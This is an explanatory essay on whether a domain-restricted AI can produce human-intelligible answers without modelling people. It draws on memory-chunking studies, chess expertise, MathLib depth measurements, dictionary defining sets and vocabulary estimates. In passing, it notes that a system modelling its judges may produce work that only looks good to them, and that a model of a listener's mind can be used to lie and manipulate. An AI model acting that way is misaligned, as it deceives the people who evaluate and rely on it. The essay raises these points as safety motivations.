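# The known-concept library: how a list of what readers already understand becomes a model of people

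## What a known-concept library is and why a memory limit needs one

A known-concept library is a list of the concepts a writer assumes readers already understand and can use without defining. Every textbook relies on such a list, though it is usually unwritten. A first course in calculus, for example, uses fractions without explaining them but defines limits. The idea matters to one strand of research into safe artificial intelligence (AI), in which designers want to keep a system ignorant of people but also want people to understand what it produces. A designer who wants both may have to write the library down and give it to the system, but a list of what people already understand looks much like a description of people.

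### Machines that know nothing about people

A human model is an AI system's representation of what people know, want, approve of or do, whether someone built it in or the system learned it. The term comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Kumar and Garrabrant. They applied it to systems that learn from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval, and to systems that imitate other aspects of human thinking without directly aiming to capture preferences. One of their examples is a program that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They urged researchers to work more on designs without such models, chiefly because a system that models its judges may produce work that only looks good to them.

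One such design is a domain-restricted AI, which learns from and works on a single subject, such as mathematics or engineering, and which its designers keep from learning about people. The term is not Kumar and Garrabrant's, but they name theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as suitable tasks because both are complex, well specified and independent of people. They add that a system that learns in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to form human models than one that learns from human text and video. In their view, independence from people is a matter of degree, since even an abstract puzzle carries a little information about whoever set it.

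Suppose that such a system proves theorems. A proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of inference, can confirm a proof of millions of steps even if no one reads it or could make sense of any step. That is sometimes enough, but the checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the axioms, not that the formal statement captures the question the mathematician had in mind. An engineer who receives a checked design also learns nothing from the check about why the design works or where it would fail if the assumptions changed. The system's designers may therefore want to require that a person be able to follow the answer.

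The direct way to ensure this is to train the system on people's reactions to explanations, which builds a human model. A more modest way is to describe the reader by a few numbers, such as how many items a person can hold in mind at once, how long an answer may be, or how deeply one definition may sit inside another. This is appealing because a whole number between 1 and 16 takes only four bits of information to specify (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and it is hard to imagine what harm a system could do with four bits of human psychology.

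### What the memory limits count

The best-known number of this kind is seven. In 1956 the psychologist George A. Miller drew attention to two limits on human performance. *The Magical Number Seven* (2015), a short summary of his article, describes both. The first is that people can tell apart only about four to eight alternatives, or 2 to 3 bits. The second is memory span, the longest list a person can repeat back in the right order immediately afterwards on half of the trials. For young adults, it is about seven items, whatever the items are. A binary digit carries 1 bit, a decimal digit 3.32 bits and a word about 10, so seven items can carry roughly 7, 23 or 70 bits.

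Miller concluded that memory span should be measured in chunks rather than bits. A limit in bits would have suited the designer of a domain-restricted AI, because a bit is the same for every reader. A chunk is a unit that a person holds in working memory (the short-term store for whatever they are thinking about) as one item because its parts are already familiar together. To most people, the string 101110011000111010 is eighteen digits, far over the limit of about seven items. A programmer who has practised reading binary digits in threes sees 101, 110, 011, 000, 111, 010 and reads them as 5, 6, 3, 0, 7, 2, which is only six items.

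Later work lowered the number without changing the unit. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, published in 2001, Nelson Cowan assembled evidence for a limit nearer four. Much of his case concerns the conditions under which researchers can observe the limit. They can overload people so that each chunk is a single item, use other methods to stop them from combining items, or look for sudden breaks in performance or indirect effects. Under these conditions, people cannot use rehearsal and long-term memory to build chunks of unknown size. This is a problem for the proposal to define intelligibility by numbers, because people reading a proof use everything they know, and the evidence for four is clearest when experimenters prevent that.

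Defining a chunk as whatever people can hold four of would also make the limit of four true by definition, so it would predict nothing. Researchers can avoid this circularity by identifying chunks with one measurement and testing the limit with another. Herbert Simon (1974) claimed in the subtitle of *How Big Is a Chunk?* that combining data from several experiments allows researchers to identify and measure a basic unit of human memory. *Constant Capacity in an Immediate Serial-Recall Task* (2004) reports what it presents as the first test of whether the number of chunks stays constant, which was delayed by the practical difficulty of measuring them. The experimenters trained people to associate pairs of words and then asked them to recall lists. By changing what people knew, the training increased the number of words they recalled, but the number of chunks stayed about the same when a lone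 word and a learned pair each counted as one.

### How chess masters fit more into the same memory

Chess offers a larger change in knowledge than word pairs do, with material that researchers can describe exactly. *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1973) compared its usefulness to psychology with that of the fruit fly to genetics. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players but can rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

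Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated his test with a master, a good amateur (Class A) and a beginner. Some positions came from games between advanced players, and others had the same pieces scattered over the board at random. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On random boards the ranking disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage evidently came from knowing the patterns that occur in real games rather than from a better memory in general.

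To find the chunks, Chase and Simon used a second task, in which the players copied a position that stayed in view. Pieces placed after a single glance were seldom more than two seconds apart, but the gap was longer when the player looked again. They therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as the boundary between two chunks. To check this rule, they looked at how the pieces were related on the board. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour and type, while such relations were much closer to chance between pieces separated by a long pause. By this measure, the master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

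They had expected everyone to recall the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3. With only one player at each level, the difference could have had almost any cause. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) reports a larger study, with 26 players and a computer display instead of wooden pieces. Masters recalled 92.0 per cent of the pieces in game positions, experts (the level between) 57.1 per cent and Class A players 32.2 per cent. On random boards the figures fell to 19.0, 13.8 and 12.4 per cent.

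Part of the 1973 anomaly arose because a player can grasp only about half a dozen pieces at once, as Gobet and Simon pointed out in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*. A master laying out a large chunk had to stop and pick up more pieces, and the two-second rule then counted that chunk as two. On a screen, the usual limit was three or four chunks, and skill made no reliable difference to the number when players saw the board for ten seconds or less. More skilled players did take in positions faster and recall larger chunks. After one second, masters recalled about as much as experts did after ten. The number of chunks is only roughly constant, however. In another Gobet and Simon experiment, from 1996, masters averaged 4.0 chunks on ordinary positions and Class A players only 2.5, while the largest chunk averaged 11.2 pieces for masters and 6.2 for Class A players.

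Gobet and Simon explain these very large chunks with templates. A template is a familiar type of position with a fixed core of perhaps a dozen pieces, plus slots that the player fills with details of the current board. In their computer model, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second and learning a new chunk takes eight seconds. So a reader's existing knowledge includes forms to fill in as well as fixed pictures and words.

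In 1973 Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from a program that simulated chess recall and estimated that a master has between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, a range that later writers often shorten to 50,000. Holding, a critic of the theory, answered that 2,500 might be enough if one chunk can represent a pattern anywhere on the board and for either side. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) tested this assumption by showing 25 players ordinary positions and positions reflected top to bottom, left to right, or both ways. Reflection changes where the pieces stand but preserves the relations between them, so a player whose chunks record only relations should recall the reflected positions just as well. Left-to-right reflection, alone or combined with the other, lowered the masters' recall from 77.3 to 62.9 per cent, and weaker players lost somewhat less. Across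 all players the drop was 10.3 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for a simulated player whose chunks all recorded exact squares. Gobet and Simon concluded that 50,000 chunks, a number comparable to an educated person's vocabulary, is not excessive.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The experiment ties chunks to places on the board, which removes much of Holding's reason for a low figure, but it does not count them. Reflecting positions top to bottom, which in effect swaps the colours, made no reliable difference to the players, so the test counts less against Holding's idea that one chunk serves both colours (which would halve the stock) than against the rest of his argument. Chase and Simon had themselves thought that a "modest vocabulary" of variants on half a dozen types of configuration would explain their master's performance. By contrast, one simulated player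 in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* had 300,000 chunks. The true figure could be well below or well above 50,000. But even Holding's 2,500 is hundreds of times larger than the three to seven items a player can hold at once, and it covers only one board game.

### The library and the test

These experiments suggest how to repair the proposal. An intelligible answer has to be short in units that the reader already has, so the definition must mention those units. Let *L* be the known-concept library, the list of concepts that the designer takes the reader to have. The description length of an answer *x* in *L* is the length of the shortest statement of *x* that uses only concepts in *L*. The test is then:

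*x* is intelligible to the reader if the description length of *x* in *L* is at most *b*.

Here *b* is a number that represents the reader's patience or capacity. Length can be measured in words, symbols or lines, as long as a named concept counts the same however much it stands for, as a chunk does in memory. No single source states the test in this form; it is a reconstruction from the memory research. A designer could also apply Cowan's number by requiring that no line use more than four concepts at once, where "concept" again means a member of *L*.

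A limit *b* excludes nothing unless the designer also fixes the library *L*. For any answer, some library contains the whole answer as a single named concept, which gives the answer a length of one. Even a proof of a million steps would then fit within the limit, since some conceivable reader has memorized it. If the designer instead restricts *L* to the basic symbols of logic, most interesting proofs will exceed any *b* that a person would tolerate.

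Ordinary cases lie between these extremes, and the library still settles them. Take the ancient theorem that no fraction squares to 2, and this proof of it in three lines:

1. Suppose that *m*² = 2*n*² for some whole numbers *m* and *n*.
2. The prime 2 occurs an even number of times in the factorisation of *m*² and an odd number of times in that of 2*n*².
3. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the two sides cannot be equal.

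Suppose *b* is five lines for two readers, Anna and Ben. Anna's library contains unique factorisation, the theorem in line 3, so for her the proof has length three and passes. Ben knows the arithmetic of whole numbers and what a prime is, but he has never met unique factorisation, so for him the proof must also prove that theorem. The usual argument first shows that a prime which divides a product divides one of its factors, and then matches two supposed factorisations prime by prime. That adds perhaps ten lines, depending on how one divides them. The proof is then about thirteen lines long and fails for Ben, although he has the same capacity as Anna and is reading the same three lines.

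There is another proof that would suit Ben:

1. Write the supposed fraction in lowest terms as *m*/*n*, so that *m*² = 2*n*².
2. Then *m*² is even, and so *m* is even.
3. Put *m* = 2*j*, which gives *n*² = 2*j*².
4. So *n* is even as well.
5. Then *m*/*n* was not in lowest terms after all.

It has five lines and just passes. A system that looked for the shortest acceptable answer would give Anna the first proof and Ben the second. The choice of library therefore affects which finished answers pass, and also steers the system towards some answers and away from others based on what a particular reader has learned.

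In a close parallel from machine learning, people who want readable statistical models often ask for sparse ones, which use only a few of the available inputs, or for shallow decision trees, which reach a result after a few yes-or-no tests. A tree that estimates the risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and smoking is easy to read. If we replace those inputs with three numbers from the inner layers of a neural network, the tree may be just as small and accurate, but no doctor could understand it. The number of inputs or branches measures readability only if the reader understands the inputs.

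*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book about systems that explain their plans to the people who work with them, argues that whether an explanation is comprehensible depends on who receives it. A physician, for example, explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and another way to colleagues. Explanation therefore needs a vocabulary that the person and the system share, but many current systems develop internal representations that may not translate into one. One remedy the book mentions is to have the machine learn a translation into an agreed vocabulary. The book also calls for the system to model the mental state of the person it is talking to, though it acknowledges that the same model can be used to lie and manipulate. A designer who has ruled out models of people can use only the agreed vocabulary, which is a known-concept library.

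### The objection

The numbers rule nothing out until someone supplies *L*, which records the concepts some group of people has. Because *L* represents what people know, it is by definition a human model. So a designer who asks a domain-restricted AI for intelligible answers must either leave "intelligible" undefined or give the system the kind of knowledge he meant to withhold.

The mirror-image experiment bears on the objection that a mathematician's library contains only mathematics, which a mathematical system has anyway. Reflecting a chess position left to right leaves its value under the rules unchanged, castling rights aside, so a system that knew only the rules would have no reason to find the original more familiar than the reflection. The players recalled the original better, so their chunks carried information beyond the rules, about which positions people actually reach. Yet that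 information need not all be peculiar to people. The king and queen start on opposite sides of the centre, so any strong player, human or machine, would probably see certain arrangements more often on one side than on the other. The strength of the objection depends on how much of the library a capable learner would form from the subject alone, and how much it could get only from acquaintance with people.

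## How explanations grow when the library is made smaller

A designer who accepts the objection may still hope to make the library harmless by shrinking it to ten or twenty primitives, which are concepts left undefined. A list that short reveals very little about anyone, and the system would use it to define everything else. Whether this works depends on how long the definitions become.

Whole numbers give the simplest case. If the only primitive is a single stroke, 999,999 takes 999,999 strokes. If the library also names ten, a hundred and so on up to a hundred thousand, the same number takes nine of each, or 54 symbols. (Ordinary notation needs only six, because it also has names for the digits and lets a digit's position carry the power of ten.) Other libraries give other lengths:

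| Library | Concepts in it | Symbols for 999,999 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 999,999 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 and 1,000 | 2 | 1,998 | 2,000 |
| Powers of ten up to 100,000 | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Powers of two up to 524,288 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Square numbers up to 998,001 | 999 | 4 | 1,003 |

The last row uses the fact that 999,999 = 999² + 43² + 10² + 7². These counts come from simple arithmetic, not from the literature. Adding the second concept cuts the length by a factor of 500, and adding the next four cuts it by a further factor of 37, while going from 20 concepts to 999 saves only eight symbols. Pruning a large library therefore lengthens explanations only slightly until few concepts remain, after which each removal can lengthen them a great deal.

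### When naming helps

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, also begin with place notation and ask how far the lesson applies to mathematics. They treat a piece of mathematics as a string of primitive symbols, and a definition or theorem as a macro, a name that can replace a string wherever it occurs. They measure the value of a set of macros with an expansion function *f*(*s*), the largest length *r* such that every string of up to *r* primitives has an equivalent of at most *s* symbols once the macros are available.

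The answer depends on how quickly the number of different strings grows with their length. In their first theorem the symbols commute, so that *ab* is the same as *ba* and only the number of each symbol matters. If there are *n* kinds of symbol and the library names the powers of a base *b* for each kind, then

*b*^(*s*/(*n*(*b*−1)) − 1) ≤ *f*(*s*) ≤ *nb* · *b*^(*s*/(*n*(*b*−1))).

The lower bound holds because a number up to *r* has at most about log *r* + 1 digits in base *b*, and each digit takes at most *b* − 1 symbols. The upper bound comes from the worst case, a number whose digits are all as large as possible, which in base ten means a row of nines. With one kind of symbol and base ten, every nine extra symbols extend the range of numbers covered tenfold. Up to 54 symbols are enough for every number up to 1,999,998 (if the library also names a million), which lies between the theorem's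 bounds of 100,000 and 10 million. The library grows by only one name for each power of ten.

Their fourth theorem concerns strings in which order matters, as it does in a written proof. Suppose there are at least two different symbols and the number of macros of each length *ℓ* is at most *cℓ*^*p*, for some constants *c* and *p*. Then *f*(*s*) < *ds* for some constant *d*, so macros can shorten the worst strings only by a fixed factor. The proof is by counting. Two symbols form 2^*r* different strings of length *r*, and a library of this size does not yield enough short statements to cover them all. With two symbols and one macro of each length, their formula allows *d* = 9, so some string of 900 symbols still takes more than 100. In the commuting case, where order does not matter, 100 symbols in base ten can express strings of more than ten billion symbols.

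The fourth theorem is about all possible strings, and people care about very few of them, so it need not apply to human mathematics even though a formal proof is an ordered string. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe human mathematics as a small ribbon within the universe of provable statements. They illustrate the size of that universe with a deliberately silly procedure that generates uninteresting statements by starting from a few propositions and joining every pair with "and" at each step. Ten propositions become roughly 10³² after five steps.

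Aksenov and colleagues give a more serious example of mathematics that is hard to shorten by naming concepts. Their example is a long logical formula that no assignment of true and false to its variables can satisfy. Researchers believe that the shortest proof for a typical formula of this kind is exponentially long and amounts to trying every assignment, and that no system of definitions would shorten it. A system that works only on mathematics could easily produce correct answers like this. They would fail a length test under any library that did not already contain them, so a failure does not always mean that the library is too small.

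### Three hundred layers of definitions

To see which model real mathematics resembles, Aksenov and colleagues measured MathLib, a large collection of definitions and theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They used the October 2025 version, which has 463,719 elements. An element's wrapped length is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in its text as written. Its unwrapped length is the number of primitives left after expanding every name, including the names inside those expansions. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of names from the element down to the primitives.

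Unwrapped length can be far greater than wrapped length. If each definition in a chain mentions the one below it twice, every definition is two symbols long as written, but the unwrapped length doubles at each level and exceeds 10⁹⁰ after 300 levels. MathLib shows a similar pattern. Its median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at most depths, with no strong trend, while its median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level. The greatest depth is about 300. One result about vector bundles is seven tokens long as written but unwraps to about 10⁴⁸ primitives, and the longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴.

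These measurements fit the commuting model with a sparse set of macros, in which long chains of short definitions are normal. They fit the ordered model badly, because a sparse library in that model has hardly any macros that contain other macros. Aksenov and colleagues infer that human mathematics is a small part of formal mathematics and that it differs from the rest in how well it compresses.

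They are careful about treating MathLib as a stand-in for human mathematics. Lean's logical system and contributors' choices partly shape the library, which is still small and unevenly developed. Automation also shortens the texts, since one token can call a procedure that fills in many steps. Token counts omit those steps, so a wrapped proof may be considerably shorter than anything a person could follow without the computer.

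For the comparison, Aksenov and colleagues counted every element above the primitives as a macro, but they do not believe this is the true "macro set". Many elements are abbreviations or trivial special cases that compress little. Others compress a great deal, such as the filter, an abstraction that brings many theorems about limits into one framework. When the researchers kept only the elements that look like definitions, the resulting set provided little compression. They regard finding the right set as a deep open problem. The macro set is the closest thing in their model to a known-concept library, so even with all of MathLib available, nobody can yet pick out the concepts that provide most of the compression.

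The figure of 10¹⁰⁴ also overstates the case against a small library, because unwrapped length counts a concept's full expansion at every mention, whereas a textbook defines a term once and then uses its name. If a typical element takes 100 tokens, the whole of MathLib comes to roughly 46 million tokens, though this is probably an underestimate because a few elements are very long. That is hundreds of thick books, but still far less than 10¹⁰⁴ tokens, and most theorems need only part of it. Even the deepest element might need only its chain of 300 definitions and whatever those mention, which would take perhaps 30,000 tokens at the least.

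But a reader who works through such a course acquires the intermediate concepts, so the designer still depends on a large library, which the reader must build before reaching the answer. The course's definitions also count towards the length of the answer, just as Ben's three-line proof grew by ten lines when it had to include unique factorisation. A limit *b* high enough to admit a course of 30,000 tokens would also admit a 30,000-token calculation that no one could follow, and the test would lose most of its purpose.

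### A dictionary from four hundred words

Ordinary language looks more promising for a small library. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) asked how many words a person must already know in order to learn all the others in a dictionary from their definitions. They treated each dictionary as a network with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. A learner can look up any word whose definition contains only known words, then use that word to understand other definitions. But if two unknown words define each other, the learner can't learn either from the definitions, so the starting set must include at least one word from every such circle.

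The researchers first removed the words that define nothing else, then the words that defined only those, and so on. What remained, which they call the Kernel, was about a tenth of the dictionary. Within it they looked for the smallest set that could define everything:

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest defining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
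| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The figures for WordNet and Webster are close to the minimum, but the exact minimum is very hard to find for large networks. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also ignored grammar, left out words such as "if" and "of", and kept only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech. A set that covered every meaning would presumably be larger. Even so, a few hundred words that define 25,000 others would make a very short library.

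Each dictionary has a vast number of different defining sets of the same minimum size, so making the list as small as possible does not determine which words go on it. Between a sixth and a half of each set comes from the fringe of the Kernel, and those words tend to be rarer and learned later than fringe words picked at random. The sets are therefore not simply the words people know best. A compiler would need information about the readers as well as the dictionary to choose a set that suits them.

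Lexicographers had already made a similar choice. The Longman and Cambridge dictionaries, both written for people with a limited English vocabulary, are supposed to define everything with about 2,000 words that users probably know, which is four or five times the minimum needed to define the other words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues traced the definitions and found that the editors had broken this rule. Some definitions used words from outside the 2,000, and some of the words had no definition.

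The minimum also shows only that definitions exist, and leaves open how long they are. Even from the whole Kernel, the most remote words in Webster are 14 steps of definition away. A made-up example gives an idea of the cost in a single passage. A doctor might write to a colleague:

> The patient has bacterial pneumonia and needs intravenous antibiotics.

In common words this becomes:

> This sick person has living things, too small to see, growing in the parts of the body that take in air. Those parts are filling with water, which makes it hard to breathe. The person needs something that kills the small living things, and someone must put it straight into the blood.

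The second version is less exact than the first, even though it has 52 words and the first has nine. It does not distinguish bacteria from fungi, which need different drugs, and "something that kills the small living things" would include bleach. Adding "but does not hurt the person" rules out bleach with six more words. Separating bacteria from fungi would take many more, and a full replacement for the first version would also have to rule out every other misreading.

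### Where people stop

If primitives make descriptions long and specialised concepts make the library large, the best size may be somewhere in between. In the table of libraries for 999,999, the sum in the last column is lowest for the powers of two, with 20 concepts and 12 symbols. Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, tested whether people's vocabulary follows a similar rule. They generated 2,000 pictures, 250 in each of eight categories. Four categories were line drawings (nuts and bolts, vehicles, gadgets and furniture) and four were towers of blocks (bridges, cities, houses and castles). Each picture had a short computer program that specified how to construct it from simple shapes or blocks.

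The researchers recruited 465 people online and asked each to write step-by-step instructions for drawing or building ten pictures from one category. People could always have described the pictures in primitives, since even a dresser in these drawings is only an arrangement of simple shapes. They used more words for more complex pictures, and they wrote about drawers and knobs when the pictures were of furniture. A circle could be a knob in one category and a wheel in another, so the word people chose depended on what kind of thing they took the picture to be.

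To find out which level of description people preferred, Wong and colleagues wrote four candidate libraries for each category, each of which contained the one before. For nuts and bolts, the base library had elementary shapes such as lines and circles. The next added polygons, the third added rings of shapes, and the last added whole types of object, such as an outer shape with a ring of holes in it. They gave each library *L* a cost:

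*C*(*L*) = |*L*| + (1/*N*) Σ |*π*_*L*|

Here |*L*| is the number of concepts in the library, *N* is the number of pictures, and |*π*_*L*| is the length of the program for one picture when written in *L*. The formula adds the size of the library to the mean length of a program. This sum typically followed a U-shaped curve. It was high for the base library because the programs were long, and high for the fullest library because the library itself was large. It tended to be lowest for one of the two libraries in the middle.

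The researchers then fitted a simple machine-translation model to pairs of programs and descriptions, and measured how well each library predicted the words people used for pictures left out of the fitting. In most categories, the libraries with the lowest cost predicted people's words best. People seem to favour parts that recur in many objects, such as windows and wheels, over single lines or whole designs.

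The evidence is fairly coarse. The researchers built the four libraries from the same nested parts they had used to generate the pictures, so people's preferred concepts may lie between the levels or outside them. The formula also gives one stored concept the same weight as one symbol in an average program, and a different weighting would move the minimum. Wong and colleagues did not test whether another person could rebuild a picture from its description, and they note that abstract terms may fail with learners who do not know them.

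The experiment gives designers a reason not to limit a library to primitives. Even when people had every opportunity to build descriptions from primitives, they tended to use larger parts, and the formula also rated the base library poorly. But the formula uses only the pictures and their programs, so if the pattern held for other subjects, a system could find a library of roughly the right size without any data about people. It would still have to guess which names and borderline concepts its readers use.

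### Finding a path to what the reader knows

A short route from the library to the answer may exist without the explainer finding it. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treat explanation as a search for that route. In their model the explainer knows *N*_R concepts, linked in a network, and shares *N*_K of them with the listener, but does not know which. The explainer brings up one concept at a time until the listener recognises one, and then builds a chain from it to the idea that needs explaining. If every concept links directly to every other, which is the most favourable arrangement, the expected number of attempts is

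*E*(*T*) = *N*_R / (*N*_K + 1).

An explainer with 10,000 concepts would need an average of ten attempts if the listener shared 999 of them, 100 if the listener shared 99, and 1,000 if the listener shared nine. Below a certain amount of common knowledge, explanation becomes very slow.

It may also be reasonable to give up. Every attempt takes time, and every failure is some evidence that the two people have little in common. Suppose they start out considering every amount of overlap equally likely. In a large network, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is a half at first and about a third after one failure. A rational pair stops once the expected benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the time, even if they share a concept that would have worked. Truong and colleagues describe an engineer who has to explain a random forest (a model that pools the results of many decision trees)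 to a doctor during a consultation. The best opening is probably the doctor's own habit of seeking second opinions, but the engineer may start with the mathematics of machine learning and run out of time.

In some ways the model is too optimistic. It assumes that a single shared concept is enough and that the listener will accept a chain of any length, whereas a proof usually needs several known concepts at once and readers tire. But much of the difficulty comes from the explainer not knowing what the listener knows, and a known-concept library would remove that problem. A system with the list could check each concept against it before writing. The library would then help in finding explanations as well as measuring them. A larger library would be better for both purposes, so cutting it down to protect the reader's privacy, or to limit the system's information, would make it less useful for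 each.

Readers can also fall behind even when they already know the vocabulary. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that they cover 372 families of results, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* contrasts this with the months or years that experts typically need to review a major result.

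Machine checking has closed only part of the gap. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version in Lean, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A limit on description length would not have solved this problem, because it applies to one answer at a time, and mathematicians would still have had 722 manuscripts to read even if all of them had passed.

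## How many concepts a reader has and how many bits it takes to list them

A small library makes explanations long, so a useful library has to contain much of what its readers already know. Nobody has counted everything a person knows, but psychologists have measured people's vocabularies for decades, and a word usually stands for at least one concept.

### Forty-two thousand words

Estimates of an adult's English vocabulary range from under 10,000 words to over 200,000. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) attributes most of this range to different definitions of a word and different tests. The highest estimate comes from a 1946 study by G. W. Hartmann, who tested students on 50 entries from an unabridged dictionary of about 400,000. The students could define 26.9 of the 50 on average, so he estimated that they knew 215,000 words. But the dictionary had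 separate entries for names, inflected forms and compounds, so his method could count "flower", "pot" and "flowerpot" as three words.

The estimate also depends on the test. In 1990 Goulden, Nation and Read cut a later edition of the dictionary to 54,000 base words and asked 20 graduates which words they knew from a sample, which gave an average of 17,200. Milton and Treffers-Daller (2013) used the same words but asked students, mostly in their first year, for a synonym or an explanation, and estimated 9,800. The lower figure may partly reflect the younger group, but it is also easier to say you know a word than to explain it.

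Brysbaert and colleagues counted lemmas. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word and covers all its inflections, so "display" and "displayed" are one lemma. They listed 61,800 lemmas that a non-specialist might want to know, excluding names, and used the list in an online test that 221,268 people took. Each session showed 67 real words and 33 invented ones and asked people which they knew. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the share of invented words a person claimed to know from the share of real ones. Someone who claimed 60 per cent of the real words and 5 per cent of the invented ones would score 55 per cent.

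The median 20-year-old native speaker of American English knew 68 per cent of the list, or about 42,000 lemmas. The lowest 5 per cent knew at most 27,000, and the highest 5 per cent knew at least 52,000. The median at age 60 was about 6,000 higher, equivalent to a gain of roughly one word every two days. The researchers compared people of different ages rather than following the same people for 40 years, so changes in schooling could explain some of the difference. They also add 4,200 expressions to the count, such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning does not follow from their parts. They did not test these expressions, but extrapolated the number from another study, which found 505 of them among the 5,000 most frequent words.

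Many lemmas are built from others. Brysbaert and colleagues grouped every word with the base word it could reasonably come from, which reduced the 42,000 lemmas to 11,100 word families. A library that listed only the 11,100 base words would be too short if readers could not reliably work out the rest. Readers can work out "effortless", but the family of "man" has 325 lemmas, including "congressman". A reader who knew only "congress" and "man" would probably not guess that a congressman sits in the House of Representatives and not in the Senate.

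The lemma count is probably too high because, as Brysbaert and colleagues warn, people may "know" a word only in the sense of knowing that it exists. Their list includes "zymurgy", which many people might recognise as English without knowing that it concerns fermentation. An explanation that used the word would count as short when measured with the library, but it would be useless to those readers. The researchers also estimate that people can actively use less than half of the words they understand, but this matters less here because following an explanation mostly requires understanding its words.

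### Twelve million bits

To convert the number of words a person knows into an amount of information, we need to know how much information they gain by learning each word. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a Fermi estimate of this, a rough calculation that aims only for the right order of magnitude. They measure learning as a reduction in uncertainty, so a learner who narrows eight equally likely possibilities to one gains 3 bits.

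They assume a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, and they picture meanings as regions in a space where similar things lie close together. A child who has never heard of an accordion has no idea where in the space the word belongs. After learning it, the child knows the region but may be unsure whether it includes concertinas. If the whole space has width *R*, the region has width *r*, and there are *N* dimensions, their formula for the information in one meaning is

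(*N*/2) log₂(*R*/*r*).

To estimate *R* and *r*, they took 10,000 random nouns from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and compared each noun's distance to near neighbours with its distance to far ones. The result was between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension. They chose 1 bit, so each dimension does about as much work as a yes-or-no question. For the number of dimensions they took 300 from earlier research on word meaning, where values run from 100 to 500. The total is then

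40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12,000,000 bits.

Everything else about the language adds less than half a million bits. The sounds that make up each word take about 10 bits per word, or 400,000 for the vocabulary, and a rough sense of how common each word is takes 2 bits per word, or 80,000. Telling the speech sounds apart takes 750 bits. For syntax, Mollica and Piantadosi counted the ways to group the words of a sentence. Three words allow two groupings, so identifying the right one takes 1 bit, while eleven words allow 16,796, which takes 14. The total for 111 textbook sentences that linguists had chosen to cover the main constructions of English is 697 bits, little more than the meanings of two words take. All of this, together with word meanings, comes to about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes.

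A bare list of the words would need only about 400,000 bits, which encode their forms. But a domain-restricted system could do little with the word "accordion" without its meaning, so most of the library's size comes from the 12 million bits for meanings.

That figure could be wrong in either direction. Mollica and Piantadosi's formula for many dimensions appears to lack a square that their formula for one dimension contains. Restoring the square removes the factor of one half, so the same distances give 1 to 4 bits per dimension and the best guess doubles to 24 million. They also acknowledge that a word's meaning may be much more precise than the distance to its nearest neighbour suggests, which would raise the figure again. The estimate also leaves out the description of the 300 axes, which a system needs to make sense of the 300 coordinates. However, they treat each meaning as separate,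 which makes the figure too high, because someone who knows "violin" already has most of what is needed for "viola".

Dictionary definitions provide a rough check on the published estimate. Choosing one word out of 40,000 takes 15.3 bits, so a ten-word definition takes about 153 bits and 40,000 definitions take about 6 million, which is within a factor of two of that estimate. This calculation is not from the literature, and it assumes the reader already knows grammar and the few hundred words that a dictionary cannot define without circularity.

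Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound rests on a very different assumption. Suppose that the learner already has all 40,000 concepts, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view of innate ideas would imply, and has to find out only which word goes with which. The first word could have any of 40,000 meanings, the second any of the 39,999 that remain, and so on. The number of possible pairings is 40,000!, the product of all the whole numbers up to 40,000, and picking out the right one takes

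log₂(40,000!) ≈ 553,809 bits.

That is about 14 bits per word instead of 300. The first word takes 15.3 bits, and the last takes none because only one meaning is left.

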